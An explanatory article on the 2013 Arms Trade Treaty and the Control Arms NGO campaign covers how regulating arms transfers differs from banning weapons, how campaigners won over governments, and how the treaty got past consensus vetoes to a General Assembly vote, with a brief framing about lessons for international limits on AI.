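# The Arms Trade Treaty and the Control Arms coalition: regulating weapons instead of banning them, and what that offers international limits on AI

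## What is the Arms Trade Treaty, and how does regulating weapons differ from banning them?

The Arms Trade Treaty is an international agreement on the cross-border trade in conventional arms, from pistols to warships. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 2 April 2013, and by 2026 it had 118 parties. The treaty does not ban any weapon, but a government that joins must examine proposed arms exports before approving them and must refuse some. Peter Woolcott, the Australian diplomat who chaired the final round of talks, describes it in *Arms Trade Treaty*, his 2014 note on the negotiations, as the first legally binding instrument on conventional arms transfers negotiated in the United Nations.

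The Arms Trade Treaty places conditions on a lawful activity, while other weapons treaties forbid a weapon altogether. International limits on artificial intelligence could follow either design, and the records of these treaties, one of them nearly thirty years long, can help test which would work better.

### Conventional arms and the case for common rules

Conventional arms are all weapons except nuclear, chemical and biological ones. The United Nations' *Conventional arms and the arms trade* notes that they are perhaps easier to define by what the category leaves out. Article 2 of the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) instead lists the eight categories the treaty covers: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Small arms, such as revolvers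 and assault rifles, are designed for one person, while light weapons, such as heavy machine guns and mortars, need a small crew.

The treaty governs the transfer of these arms, and "transfer" covers export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering. Transit is passage through a third country, and trans-shipment is moving cargo from one ship or vehicle to another on the way. Brokering is arranging a deal between buyer and seller, often without handling the goods. Moving a state's own weapons abroad for use by its own forces does not count as a transfer, as long as the state keeps ownership of them.

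Campaigners wanted common rules because separate national rules left so much uncovered. *Shattered Lives* (Hillier and Wood, 2003) gives the example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In November 2001 Amnesty International found ammunition around the city of Kisangani, where fighting had killed many civilians. It included cartridges for Chinese, North Korean and Russian heavy machine guns, South African rifles, and Russian, Bulgarian or Slovak grenade launchers. No single supplier could have stopped that flow by refusing to sell. British law at the time did not even prevent British pilots and air cargo companies from carrying weapons from other countries to forces in the Congo that were committing mass abuses.

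Afghanistan illustrated a different weakness. The United States armed the Mujahideen, who fought the Soviet occupation, until 1991, and according to Hillier and Wood, the Taliban and their rivals in the Northern Alliance later used some of those supplies. Arms last for decades and change hands, and the treaty's term for one form of this is diversion, the movement of arms from their authorised recipient to an unauthorised user or use.

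There was also a commercial reason. A government that turns down a doubtful customer may lose the sale to a competitor with looser rules, and Woolcott recalls that exporting states hoped agreed standards would let them compete on equal terms. Earlier efforts had not achieved this. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed in 1991 to draw up export guidelines, but they fell out and the process was over by 1992. Hillier and Wood put these countries' share of the world's conventional arms exports at 88 per cent. The European Union's 1998 code of conduct covered only its own members, and the UN's 2001 programme of action on small arms was not legally binding.

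Before the Arms Trade Treaty, no general, binding international law governed the arms trade outside the UN Security Council's embargoes, which bound every UN member. Campaigners often said that international law regulated the trade in bananas more tightly than the trade in guns, a slogan that left out those embargoes.

The human rights group Amnesty International, the aid organisation Oxfam and the International Action Network on Small Arms, an alliance of more than 500 non-governmental groups, launched a joint campaign called Control Arms in London on 9 October 2003 (Amnesty International, 2003). On the same day, they published a draft treaty and asked governments to adopt it by 2006 (RFE/RL, 2003). Their main demand was that no state should export arms to places where they were likely to be used for grave violations of human rights or the laws of war.

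*Shattered Lives*, the launch report, put deaths from arms at more than half a million a year. A later campaign sheet, Amnesty International UK's *Frequently Asked Questions*, split a similar total into at least 250,000 deaths a year in armed conflict and an estimated 300,000 armed killings outside it. These are rough figures from advocates. If the split is even approximately right, more than half of the killing happened outside war, where a treaty on international transfers could help only indirectly, by limiting the supply of guns that reach criminals and abusive police.

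### Permitted unless, or forbidden

A regulatory treaty keeps an activity legal but sets conditions on it, such as a licence and a risk assessment. A ban treaty outlaws a whole class of weapon or activity for its parties. The two differ in whether the activity is allowed by default, before anyone has shown anything about the particular case.

Suppose an export official receives two applications, one for rifles and one for anti-personnel mines, and her country belongs to both the Arms Trade Treaty and the treaty that bans such mines. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, she may approve the rifles unless the sale falls under one of a few absolute prohibitions or she finds an "overriding risk" of serious harm, a threshold the treaty does not define. She must refuse the mines, however good the buyer's record is.

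The default matters because most real cases are uncertain, and in those cases a regulatory treaty permits the activity while a ban treaty does not. Shortly after the Arms Trade Treaty took effect, the campaigner Nicholas Gilby complained in *Addressing some misconceptions about the Arms Trade Treaty* that commentators were describing it as a ban on arms sales that might serve human rights abuses. He correctly argued that the treaty does not oblige a seller to refuse a sale merely because the buyer might commit some violations.

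Bans and regulations also require different evidence of a breach. An outsider can establish that a country still has mines in a warehouse years after the deadline for destroying them. An arms sale that leads to harm is much weaker evidence, because the question is whether the exporting government properly assessed the risk when it issued the licence, and that government made the assessment itself.

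Both types of treaty have exceptions. The Arms Trade Treaty generally allows arms transfers but prohibits some outright, such as those that would break a UN arms embargo. The Mine Ban Treaty bans mines but lets its parties keep a few for training deminers. The Arms Trade Treaty also applies only when arms move between countries, leaving states free to make and own them, whereas the bans cover a weapon from design to destruction.

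Three ban treaties serve as the comparison:

- The Mine Ban Treaty (1997) forbids its parties to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on them or coming near. ICBL's *Treaty in Detail*, from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, lists further duties, among them to destroy stockpiles within four years and to clear mined land within ten.
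- The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) outlaws the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of weapons that scatter many small bomblets over a wide area.
- The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess, transfer or use nuclear weapons, or to threaten their use.

Lawyers and campaigners connect these bans with humanitarian disarmament, meaning weapons law and campaigning whose stated aim is to prevent human suffering. In *Ending Civilian Suffering*, the legal scholar Bonnie Docherty (2013) contrasts it with an older kind of disarmament that served the security of states. Her examples of the older kind, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, are also bans, so a ban need not have a humanitarian motive. Docherty wrote before the Arms Trade Treaty existed, and she tied humanitarian disarmament to absolute prohibitions,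 combined with measures such as aid to victims and the clearance of unexploded weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty does not meet that standard, because it prohibits no weapon and its preamble acknowledges that victims need care without obliging anyone to provide it.

The political scientist Denise Garcia (2015), in *Humanitarian security regimes*, uses a broader category that groups the treaty with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, because it protects civilians by restricting what states may do. The treaty's text partly supports both the broader and the narrower view, since its stated purposes include "reducing human suffering" as well as promoting peace and security and building confidence among states that trade in arms. It seems best to separate a treaty's aim from whether it allows or forbids by default. A humanitarian campaign can ask for either a ban or regulation, and Control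 Arms asked for regulation.

### Why the campaign did not ask for a ban

The founders of Control Arms openly admired the Mine Ban Treaty. They believed that public pressure and willing governments had together produced it and could produce an arms trade treaty in the same way, but they did not seek to ban arms. Hillier and Wood wrote that arms have a legitimate though strictly limited use, since states may need them to protect their people from attack and peacekeepers carry them. Amnesty International UK later gave nearly the same explanation for not wanting the arms trade stopped altogether.

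Governments held this position far more firmly. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises an inherent right of self-defence, and the Charter does not forbid states to own conventional arms or to use them lawfully. *Conventional arms*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that this is why people speak of "arms control" more often than "disarmament" for these weapons. The preamble of the Arms Trade Treaty goes further and recognises the "legitimate political, security, economic and commercial interests of States" in the trade. The treaty's principles affirm states' interest in producing, exporting and importing arms as well as in acquiring them. Signing such a treaty is hard to reconcile with the view that the trade itself is wrong and should end.

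Most countries cannot build their own tanks and aircraft, so a ban on the trade alone would have cut off their supply while states with arms factories stayed armed. Woolcott notes that importing states came to the talks wanting it made clearer that they were free to choose their own defences.

States could ban mines and cluster munitions, which are also conventional arms, because these weapons are inherently indiscriminate. That is the usual reason, and the one UNODA gives. A buried mine can be set off by a soldier or a child. With a rifle, the user chooses the target, so the danger of a sale lies largely in who the buyer is. This is an argument for licensing, since buyers have to be judged one at a time.

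It is a good argument but not, I think, the whole explanation, because indiscriminate weapons can still be useful ones.

Garcia points out that armies across the world recognised a military use for both mines and cluster munitions, and that cluster munitions made up about 80 per cent of United States artillery. States lost something by giving up these weapons, but they could do so because they kept other means of defending themselves. No state would have kept such means if it had renounced all conventional arms.

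Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British group whose website carried Gilby's article, calls for an end to the international arms trade. Control Arms did not call for this, and it gained allies as a result. According to Amnesty International UK, the British defence industry and the unions representing its workers supported the proposed treaty.

### How the treaty came to bind states

The main dates are these:

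- **9 October 2003:** Control Arms begins its campaign.
- **2 April 2013:** the General Assembly adopts the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.
- **3 June 2013:** the treaty opens for signature, and 67 states sign on the first day, by the count of the Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground?* (2014).
- **24 December 2014:** the treaty enters into force.
- **26 August 2026:** the treaty's secretariat counts 118 parties.

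Adopting a treaty settles its wording but binds no state, so a government can vote for a text and never join it. A state that then signs the treaty declares its support and should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is not bound by the full terms until it ratifies. Ratification is the formal act by which a state confirms its consent, usually after its parliament or another domestic authority has approved the treaty. Some states call this step acceptance or approval, which has the same effect.

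A state can also join by accession, which has the same effect as signing and then ratifying but takes one step. Under the United Nations text, states could sign only until the treaty entered into force, so a state that had not signed by then has to accede if it wants to join. China joined this way. A state that has ratified or acceded is a State Party.

A treaty enters into force when it becomes law for the states that have joined it. The Arms Trade Treaty did so ninety days after its fiftieth ratification, and states that join later also wait ninety days. Ecuador became the 118th party on 25 February 2026, and the ATT Secretariat's *The Arms Trade Treaty in force since 2014* dates the start of its obligations to 26 May. The treaty took almost 19 months from its opening for signature to enter into force, while the Mine Ban Treaty took 15. These are Garcia's own dates, and they contradict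 her claim that the Arms Trade Treaty entered into force faster than any other arms control agreement.

A party may also leave, on ninety days' notice. A signatory has no membership to withdraw from, so if it changes its mind it can only give notice that it does not intend to become a party. This is informally called unsigning, and the United States has done it. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026) still lists the United States among the 25 signatories as of August 2026, with a note that one of them no longer intends to join. Another 52 states have neither signed nor acceded. Membership is lowest in Asia, which has a quarter of the world's states but 9 per cent of the treaty's parties.

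## How did the campaign win governments over?

The idea of a binding agreement on arms transfers was ten years old when Control Arms began its campaign in 2003. *The Birth and the Heart of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Wood and Abdul-Rahim, 2015) traces it to Amnesty International's London offices in late 1993, where four advocates from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) drafted a code of conduct for arms exporters. Governments showed little interest for most of that decade. But in December 2006, 153 of them voted at the United Nations to begin work on a treaty that only three had publicly supported three years earlier.

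### From a code of conduct to a treaty

Amnesty took up arms exports after revelations that Idi Amin's death squads in Uganda had used military equipment from Britain. Similar revelations followed about German and American supplies. Mack and Wood recall in *Civil society and the drive towards an Arms Trade Treaty*, a campaigners' history from early 2010, that Amnesty's governing body agreed during the 1980s to press for strict legal control of military and police exports. The 1993 draft applied this policy to the European Union as a tactical starting point. The EU already had eight criteria for arms exports, but they were voluntary and the NGOs thought them badly drafted.

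In 1995 the NGOs reworked the draft as an International Code of Conduct on Arms Transfers, which would have required states to authorise every transfer explicitly. Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, recruited other laureates to promote it, including Desmond Tutu and the Dalai Lama, and they launched it in 1997. The EU adopted its own code the following year but did not make it legally binding until 2008. In the United States, Senator John Kerry and his allies in Congress secured a law directing the president to negotiate an international code, but the Clinton administration made little effort to do so. *Lessons learned*, by Isbister and Tricot O'Farrell, says the international code failed because governments considered it over-ambitious.

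The NGOs responded by working with lawyers from Cambridge University and Amnesty to turn the code into a draft Framework Convention on International Arms Transfers, which they had circulated to all UN member states by 2000. They also changed their argument, now presenting the rules as obligations that states already had. Governments had promised to obey UN arms embargoes and to respect the Geneva Conventions, which protect civilians and prisoners in war. They also had a duty not to help others break international law. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies such rules, put this duty in writing in 2001, stating that a state that knowingly assists another state's wrongful act is itself responsible. On this view, a government that sells rifles knowing that the buyer will massacre civilians with them is already breaking the law, and a treaty would only spell out what the law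 means for arms.

It was more awkward for a government to deny obligations under treaties it had ratified than to dismiss a new code as idealistic. Arias said that an arms trade treaty would "make legal ties out of the moral ties" that states already recognised. Denise Garcia quotes him in her introduction to *Civil Society and Disarmament 2014* (Garcia, Chan and colleagues, 2015), a UN collection of essays by diplomats. She credits the NGOs with helping to show that those ties existed in human rights law and the law of war.

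The new argument was partly a matter of presentation. Mack and Wood write that Amnesty's policy had rested on international law from the outset, and they concede that some of the proposed rules reflected widely accepted norms rather than binding law. The NGOs were also asking states to accept a new obligation. The existing duty depends on what the seller knows, but the Global Principles, which the NGOs published in 2005 with footnotes linking each rule to existing agreements, called for governments to refuse any transfer that carried a "substantial risk" of serious violations. A seller may face such a risk without knowing that violations will occur. The NGOs softened this test by assuring governments that isolated abuses would not put a country on a blacklist. Each decision would concern one proposed transfer, and a refusal would last only as long as the risk did.

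From 2001 the NGOs also promoted the convention under a new name, "the Arms Trade Treaty", to reach people who would never read a framework convention.

### One champion in each region

In October 2003, Mali, Costa Rica and Cambodia were the only governments that publicly backed the proposal. Green and Macdonald (2015), in *Power and Change*, Oxfam's own case study of the campaign, recall that the others called it "too idealistic" or unrealistic. None of the three was a significant arms exporter, so they could not deliver a treaty by themselves. The campaigners planned to find one champion government in each region that would promote the proposal to its neighbours, and to let support spread from there.

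To interest politicians at home, the coalition ran the Million Faces petition, which collected photographs instead of signatures from people in more than 160 countries. In June 2006 Julius Arile, a Kenyan survivor of armed violence and the millionth person to join, presented the petition to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. Much of the shift among governments had already happened by then, with 55 states speaking in favour of a treaty at a UN meeting on small arms in mid-2005. If the petition changed minds, it probably did so while campaigners were collecting the photographs in each country.

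Popular campaigning was harder for a regulatory treaty than for a ban. Mack and Wood admit that the coalition struggled to turn case-by-case licensing into a message as powerful as "ban landmines", and that press attention was limited. Marilyn Croser, who worked on the campaign from 2006 to 2009, remembers it differently in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Achieving a binding instrument on business & human rights*. She found the case easy to make because most people dislike the idea that anyone can buy an AK-47. Both recollections are plausible, since the problem was easier to describe than the remedy.

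Britain was the first major exporter to support the treaty, and its endorsement mattered more than any other in these years. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, announced it at the Labour Party conference in September 2004, according to Green and Macdonald (Croser dates it to October). Isbister and Tricot O'Farrell say this "shifted the campaign into another gear", and that other EU members and many African and Latin American governments then followed. Britain largely led the treaty's "co-authors", the group that wrote the UN resolutions on it. The other members were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan and Kenya. Costa Rica was the only one of the three original supporters in the group. The regional strategy won the proposal support in many parts of the world, but the order of events suggests that many governments took it seriously only after a large exporter had done so.

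### Sorting states, issue by issue

By 2006 the campaigners kept colour-coded spreadsheets that sorted governments into champions, progressive supporters, swingers, undecided and sceptics. They recorded each government's view of the treaty as a whole and of particular elements, such as human rights or sustainable development, which showed lobbyists when a government favoured the treaty but opposed one of its clauses. They worked through the champions and tried to win over the governments in the middle and isolate the sceptics. Amnesty also tracked voting patterns to target its lobbying at potential blockers and champions, according to an evaluation that Amnesty International (2014) commissioned from an independent consultant, Carolyn Norris.

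A UN consultation in 2007 gave these lists a firmer basis. Such consultations usually draw ten or twelve replies from governments, but this one drew 101. Mack and Wood say NGOs prompted or assisted many of them. A review of 92 of the replies found that 72 governments accepted that they should assess whether a buyer might use the arms for at least some violations of human rights or the laws of war.

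The coalition adapted its approach to individual opponents. Chinese officials distrusted Western NGOs, but China had an interest in African stability, so African campaigners led the contacts with Beijing and urged their own governments to raise the treaty too. African opposition had already affected a Chinese arms shipment in April 2008, when dock workers in South Africa and Angola refused to unload the *An Yue Jiang*, a Chinese ship carrying three million rounds of ammunition for Zimbabwe. After protests across southern Africa, China said it would recall the ship. Green and Macdonald attribute China's acceptance of small arms and ammunition in the treaty "at least in part" to the African strategy, but they cite no Chinese official in support, and many African governments wanted those items covered for their own reasons.

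In the Middle East, the coalition aimed to prevent a united Arab bloc against the treaty, never expecting to win over the whole region. It sent Arabic-speaking campaigners from the region to talk to officials. Morocco, Libya, Tunisia and Jordan consistently voted in favour, while others abstained.

Campaigners used regional agreements to build support for a global treaty. They pressed the EU to strengthen its code and lobbied West African governments to replace a moratorium on arms transfers with a convention. In both cases they asked for the rules they wanted in the global treaty, including a risk assessment before each transfer and a refusal where the risk of serious violations was high. States that already applied such rules had less to fear from a global version and had a reason to want their competitors bound as well.

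Many smaller delegations had votes but few lawyers. In 2010, following its experience in climate negotiations, Oxfam set up ATT Legal, a network offering them free-standing legal help. By July 2012 the network's database listed 65 lawyers across all continents. A small group of them worked on the draft text with friendly delegations during the talks.

Campaigners also joined government delegations. Rodrigo Pintado, one of Mexico's negotiators, explains in the UN collection that Mexico's delegation included an NGO representative who could attend closed meetings and pass on what was happening. Green and Macdonald count at least 15 campaigners on government delegations by the final negotiations. These campaigners did not speak for governments. From 2011, the coalition also helped to assemble a second group of champion states, with Mexico, Norway and New Zealand, later joined by Nigeria and Trinidad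 and Tobago. The co-author states wanted broad agreement, and this group pushed them towards a stronger text. It faced governments willing to weaken the treaty to keep Russia and China in the negotiations.

### Why manufacturers and investors could be allies

Britain's defence industry had its own motive for supporting the treaty. British firms already operated under national export controls, and a treaty could impose similar rules on foreign competitors. Croser links the British government's endorsement to the decision of the Defence Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, to back the treaty as a way of "levelling the playing field". Her account does not establish whether the industry influenced the government or the government influenced the industry, but a minister could endorse the treaty more easily with the industry's support.

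A ban would have offered these companies no such bargain, because a firm gains nothing from equal rules that forbid it to sell its product. The Arms Control Association's *How to Reach Consensus on an Arms Trade Treaty* argued for bringing the defence industry into the debate and described the aim as more effective regulation that would not reduce the scope for legal trade. But firms that wanted their rivals held to British standards had no commercial reason to want those standards raised.

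The manufacturers gave the campaign credibility and contacts. In 2006 their association joined Control Arms in presenting the British part of the Million Faces petition to the Foreign Office, and the unusual pairing attracted press interest. Support spread to other European firms, and these connections helped campaigners reach companies in North America. Those companies never publicly supported the treaty, but campaigners believe they helped by not opposing it. This is possible but hard to verify.

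Oxfam courted investors separately, at meetings in London, Paris, New York and Brussels. By 2012 it claimed the support of investors worth 3 trillion dollars, including the banks Crédit Agricole and Standard Chartered. Green and Macdonald do not identify any government position or treaty clause that this support changed. The coalition also sought out people arms manufacturers might listen to, such as retired generals and former war correspondents.

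### People and money

The campaign had two parallel structures, according to *Non-state Actors in World Politics*, a master's thesis (Utnes 2010) that draws on interviews with staff at the three founding organisations. Those organisations, Amnesty, Oxfam and the International Action Network on Small Arms, did most of the public campaigning under the Control Arms name, while a steering committee of 16 to 18 NGOs set policy. Most interviewees thought the three large organisations had more influence over the direction of the work. The steering committee chose a convener each year, usually from the global South. The first was the Arias Foundation, and the Brazilian group Instituto Sou da Paz later held the role.

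For the main UN meetings, the coalition assembled teams of 250 to 300 people from its member organisations. Regional leads and the heads of the law, policy, research and media teams formed a leadership group that could make decisions quickly. Isbister and Tricot O'Farrell say the coalition constantly struggled to act quickly while giving every member a meaningful role.

Green and Macdonald put the budget of Oxfam's core team at about £400,000 a year, and that of the Control Arms secretariat at about $500,000 a year from 2011. They give no total for the campaign and no number of paid staff. These two figures understate the cost because other members also contributed, mainly in staff time. From 2008, almost all the money for Oxfam's arms control work came from donors who restricted its use. One of them was DFID, the British aid ministry, so Britain was helping to pay for advocacy for a treaty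 that its own diplomats were promoting.

Oxfam originally planned to campaign for three years. After the 2006 vote, its staff debated whether to continue, and some saw the work as a distraction from emergency relief. The campaign became Oxfam's longest thematic campaign, and the coalition published 50 reports over ten years.

### Did the campaign cause the treaty?

The campaign's strongest claim to credit is for originating the proposal. NGOs drafted the code and the framework convention years before any group of governments put a treaty to the UN, and both diplomats and campaigners readily confirm this. Pintado calls it "no secret" that organisations such as Amnesty played a pivotal role in developing the idea.

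Oxfam is convinced that the campaign "substantially improved" the treaty's content, according to Green and Macdonald, who cite a 2012 review whose evaluators called this degree of influence "very unusual". The review is unpublished. Green and Macdonald describe it as external in one place and as DFID's in another, and DFID was a funder. Its evidence is largely praise from officials and cases in which governments repeated Oxfam's research, sometimes word for word. Liberia's president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, drew heavily on that research in her statement to the 2012 negotiations. This shows that delegations read the reports and found them useful, but Liberia might have taken the same position without them. The evaluators finished before states had agreed on a text, so they could not say which passages of the final treaty the campaign had changed.

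Academic work does not close this gap. Utnes says he does not try to measure how much influence the NGOs had. Whall and Pytlak (2014), in *The Role of Civil Society in the International Negotiations on the Arms Trade Treaty*, examine the 2012 and 2013 talks and conclude that the coalition affected important parts of the text, and that its success depended on working closely with like-minded states. However, they suggest that the negotiators are perhaps the best judges of its influence. They also quote the UN Secretary-General thanking civil society on the day the treaty was adopted, but ceremonial thanks are weak evidence of causation. Some academics also took part in the campaign. ICRAC, a committee of experts on military robots, reported that several of its members, including Matthew Bolton of Pace University, had supported the coalition's lobbying, with an emphasis on making the text cover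 emerging weapons technologies.

The diplomats' essays in the UN collection offer more specific evidence, though the diplomats were allies of the campaign. Pintado says that NGOs and like-minded governments together pressed exporters who wanted to leave out small arms and ammunition, and that NGOs insisted on human rights criteria despite objections from some importers. He also describes how the first full draft, in July 2012, disappointed supporters of a strong treaty. Mexico, a few other governments and NGO representatives responded with a joint statement of concern, and campaigners helped to gather the backing of 74 countries. The campaign was not the only cause, because small arms were already a priority for many African and Latin American states. The NGOs contributed to these parts of the treaty by organising governments that largely agreed with them.

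Diplomats did some of this work without the NGOs. Maritza Chan, Costa Rica's lead negotiator, recalls drafting a proposal on public reporting with colleagues from Japan and Lithuania, then finding 37 supporters for it. Governments also influenced the NGOs. Tomoaki Ishigaki of Japan's mission to the UN notes that governments told NGOs which ideas were unattainable, so the NGOs could reformulate them.

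The coalition's defeats help to test claims about its influence. In February 2012 Aymeric Elluin of Amnesty said that the chairman's paper for the coming talks matched 70 per cent of its recommendations, according to IPS's *Rights Groups Warn Against Diluted Arms Trade Treaty* (2012). Wood and Abdul-Rahim say that the chairman's earlier proposals had also reflected many of the coalition's views, but that negotiators then weakened them to accommodate sceptical states. The campaign had asked for the treaty to cover arms-production machinery and technical assistance, but it covers neither. The treaty does cover ammunition, but fewer of its rules apply to ammunition than to the weapons that fire it.

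Sustainable development is the clearest case of the campaign losing a clause it wanted when other states resisted. Oxfam had made sustainable development a theme of the campaign and held workshops on it from London to Tokyo, and Chan proposed wording on it with the support of 40 states. But the final text dropped the explicit reference to it.

Other explanations for the treaty's success start with governments. *The UK's role in the UN Arms Trade Treaty*, published in the British government's Civil Service Quarterly, credits British diplomatic leadership with securing approval. The United States reversed its position and first voted for the process in 2009, after the Obama administration took office. Stavrianakis (2018), a critical scholar of the arms trade, interprets the negotiations and the text as a contest between modes of militarism, which gives less weight to humanitarian persuasion.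 The British explanation is hard to separate from the campaign's own, since Straw's endorsement came after intense lobbying by NGOs and had the support of an industry that expected to benefit.

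## How did the treaty get past the states that blocked it?

Between 2006 and 2013 a large majority of governments wanted an arms trade treaty, but the rules of the negotiating conferences let any single state block it. The United States halted the talks in July 2012, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text in March 2013. After the first failure, supporters had written into the second conference's mandate a way to take the treaty back to the UN General Assembly. They prevailed because states can vote there.

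### How every state came to hold a veto

The Assembly began cautiously. Its December 2006 resolution (61/89) asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and set up a group of experts. Only the United States voted against it, and 24 states abstained (Fellmeth 2012, *The U.N. Arms Trade Treaty*). The experts met three times in 2008 under Roberto García Moritán, an Argentine diplomat. They observed that most illicit arms traffic begins with a legal sale but made no concrete suggestions about what a treaty should contain. A working group open to all states followed in 2009. Woolcott notes that it met twice and produced a procedural report without recommendations.

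The General Assembly decided to negotiate a treaty on 2 December 2009, in resolution 64/48. The new Obama administration was willing to support a treaty, but Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, said the United States would take an active part only as long as the conference worked under "the rule of consensus decision-making" (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2009). The Assembly accepted this condition, and the resolution convened a four-week conference for 2012 "on the basis of consensus". It passed by 151 votes to 1 with 20 abstentions, according to *Voting Record (A/RES/64/48)*, and this time the lone opponent was Zimbabwe.

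According to the Arms Control Association, Clinton argued that consensus would secure the widest possible support and avoid loopholes for irresponsible exporters. The argument has some merit, because a large exporter outside the treaty could make the sales that members refuse. The rule also gave Washington control over a text that touched on guns, a sensitive subject at home. Clinton did not give this as a reason, but it probably influenced the US position.

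Critics attacked the condition from both sides. In Amnesty International's *US joins Arms Trade Treaty talks, but at high price* (2009), Amnesty and Oxfam welcomed American support but warned that giving every state a veto would weaken the treaty. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, objected that the United States could not ensure that the talks would keep to the consensus rule. Both conferences did keep to it, but Heritage's concern was borne out when the Assembly then adopted the treaty without consensus.

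In UN practice, consensus means that no state formally objects, so a government that dislikes a text can still let it through. Russia took roughly this position in 2013, when its delegate said his government was ready "not to object" but could not give the treaty unambiguous support. The drawback is that every government can ask for concessions in return for not objecting, whether or not it intends to join.

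### July 2012: Washington asks for more time

A preparatory committee held four sessions between July 2010 and February 2012. The conference then lost almost two of its twenty working days to a dispute over the status of Palestine and the Holy See. Governments still disagreed about basic questions. Fellmeth reports that China and Iran opposed including small arms in the treaty, and that the United States, China and India opposed including ammunition. Moritán, now the conference's president, circulated a full draft on 24 July and a revised one on 26 July, the day before the deadline.

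Matthew Bolton, a political scientist who had supported the coalition's lobbying, watched the last day and described it in *Finding Beauty in the Ugly End to the Arms Trade Treaty Conference*, published in Global Policy. China called the draft "a very good basis" but refused to let regional organisations such as the European Union join the treaty unless the EU lifted its arms embargo on China by the end of the day. The American delegate, Thomas Countryman, then told the conference that his government needed more time to resolve its concerns. Russia asked for another two or three weeks, and Cuba and North Korea also wanted more time. According to an Arms Control Association analysis, the American move gave Russia and others cover.

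Countryman's objections were fairly narrow. In *Bid to Craft Arms Trade Treaty Stalls*, Zughni and Kimball list a clause protecting existing defence contracts, an ambiguous reference to states' "relevant international obligations", and the wording on transit. None of these concerned the treaty's scope or its criteria for refusing a sale, and several diplomats told them the draft already respected American red lines. Many campaigners suspected that the real reason was the presidential election in November. The day before Countryman raised his objections, 51 senators had told President Obama that they would oppose any treaty that did not explicitly recognise lawful activities with firearms. The timing is suggestive, but Countryman also had a case on substance. He argued that the clause on defence contracts, which India had insisted on over the objections of many states, could undermine the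 treaty's goals.

The United States may not have been the only obstacle. Supporters had been more worried about Algeria, Egypt, Iran, North Korea and Syria, none of which had publicly ruled out consensus before Countryman spoke. His request meant they did not have to. Judging by what happened eight months later, at least three of them would probably have blocked the text even without it.

### The route back to the Assembly

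On the last afternoon of the July conference, Mexico read out a statement on behalf of more than 90 countries, including Britain, France and Germany, which had expected to adopt the draft that day. They could have taken the draft straight to a vote in the General Assembly. *Arms Trade Treaty Conference* (Nuland, 2012), a State Department press statement, said that the United States opposed such a vote and wanted a second round of talks, again decided by consensus.

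Supporters agreed to the second round but changed what would happen if it failed. Isbister and Tricot O'Farrell say that the July conference had no procedure to follow if states failed to agree, and that NGOs lobbied for one that autumn. Resolution 67/234A of 24 December 2012 convened a final conference for 18 to 28 March 2013, with the same rules of procedure and the July draft as its basis. The Assembly also kept the subject on its agenda for the rest of its session and told the conference's president to report back as soon as possible after 28 March. Neither provision mentioned a vote, but once the president had reported, any group of states could put the text to the Assembly as a resolution. Woolcott, the conference's president, calls the arrangement "an off-ramp".

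The March conference had only nine working days. Woolcott had settled seating for Palestine and the Holy See in advance, and he appointed 11 facilitators to hold informal talks on the hardest parts. He issued three drafts, each stronger than the last. On 28 March he proposed the third for adoption, and Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Iran and Ecuador later complained that some delegates had tried to redefine consensus, presumably so that three objectors could not block adoption. Woolcott ruled that there was no consensus. The three objectors then let the conference adopt by consensus a report that sent the matter back to the Assembly, where they could be outvoted.

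Five days later, Costa Rica introduced the treaty in the Assembly on behalf of 64 other states. The United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’ to Arms Trade*, a press summary of the debate, gives the objectors' reasons. Iran wanted the treaty to ban arming foreign occupiers, and Syria wanted it to ban arming unauthorised groups, which were fighting the Syrian government at the time. North Korea objected to exporters judging importers' human rights records.

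The official count is 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions and 13 members not voting. Some accounts give higher totals because Angola and Cape Verde later told the UN Secretariat that they had meant to vote in favour (UNODA, 2013). The record lists Angola among the abstentions and Cape Verde as absent, so counting both as votes in favour gives 156 to 3, with 22 abstentions. The Foreign Policy Association's *Update to 26 of March entry* reported 155 votes because it counted only Angola's change.

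Adopting the treaty by a vote in the General Assembly took away the objectors' control over the text but imposed no obligations on them. It also helped that the objectors were isolated. In July 2012 the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, had held up the talks, even though supporters had accepted the consensus rule to bring it in. In April 2013 it voted in favour. If it had objected again, the Assembly could still have voted, but its members would have had to decide whether the treaty was worth having without the United States.

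### What the second round changed

The legal commentary *We have an Arms Trade Treaty! But the hard work starts now* (2013) suggests thanking the United States for blocking agreement in July 2012, because the later text was much better. Isbister and Tricot O'Farrell also think the first failure was probably for the best. Comparing the United Nations' *The draft of the Arms Trade Treaty* (2012) with the adopted articles largely supports this view.

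| Subject | Draft of July 2012 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Atrocities | No transfers "for the purpose of facilitating" genocide, crimes against humanity and certain war crimes | No transfers if the state knows that the arms would be used for such crimes, or for attacks on civilians |
| Peace and security | Exporter assesses the effect, but a bad result does not oblige it to refuse | Exporter must refuse if there is an overriding risk of harm |
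| Gender-based violence | Exporter considers feasible measures to avoid it | Exporter must take the risk into account in its assessment |
| Organised crime | Exporter considers feasible measures to avoid it | One of the risks that can require refusal |
| Diversion | Exporter considers feasible measures to avoid it | Exporter must assess the risk |
| Ammunition | Prohibitions and risk assessment apply to exports | Risk assessment applies to exports, prohibitions to all transfers |
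| Corruption and harm to the buyer's development | Exporter considers feasible measures to avoid them | Not among the export criteria |
| Ratifications needed for entry into force | 65 | 50 |
| Amendments | By consensus only | By three-quarters majority if consensus fails |

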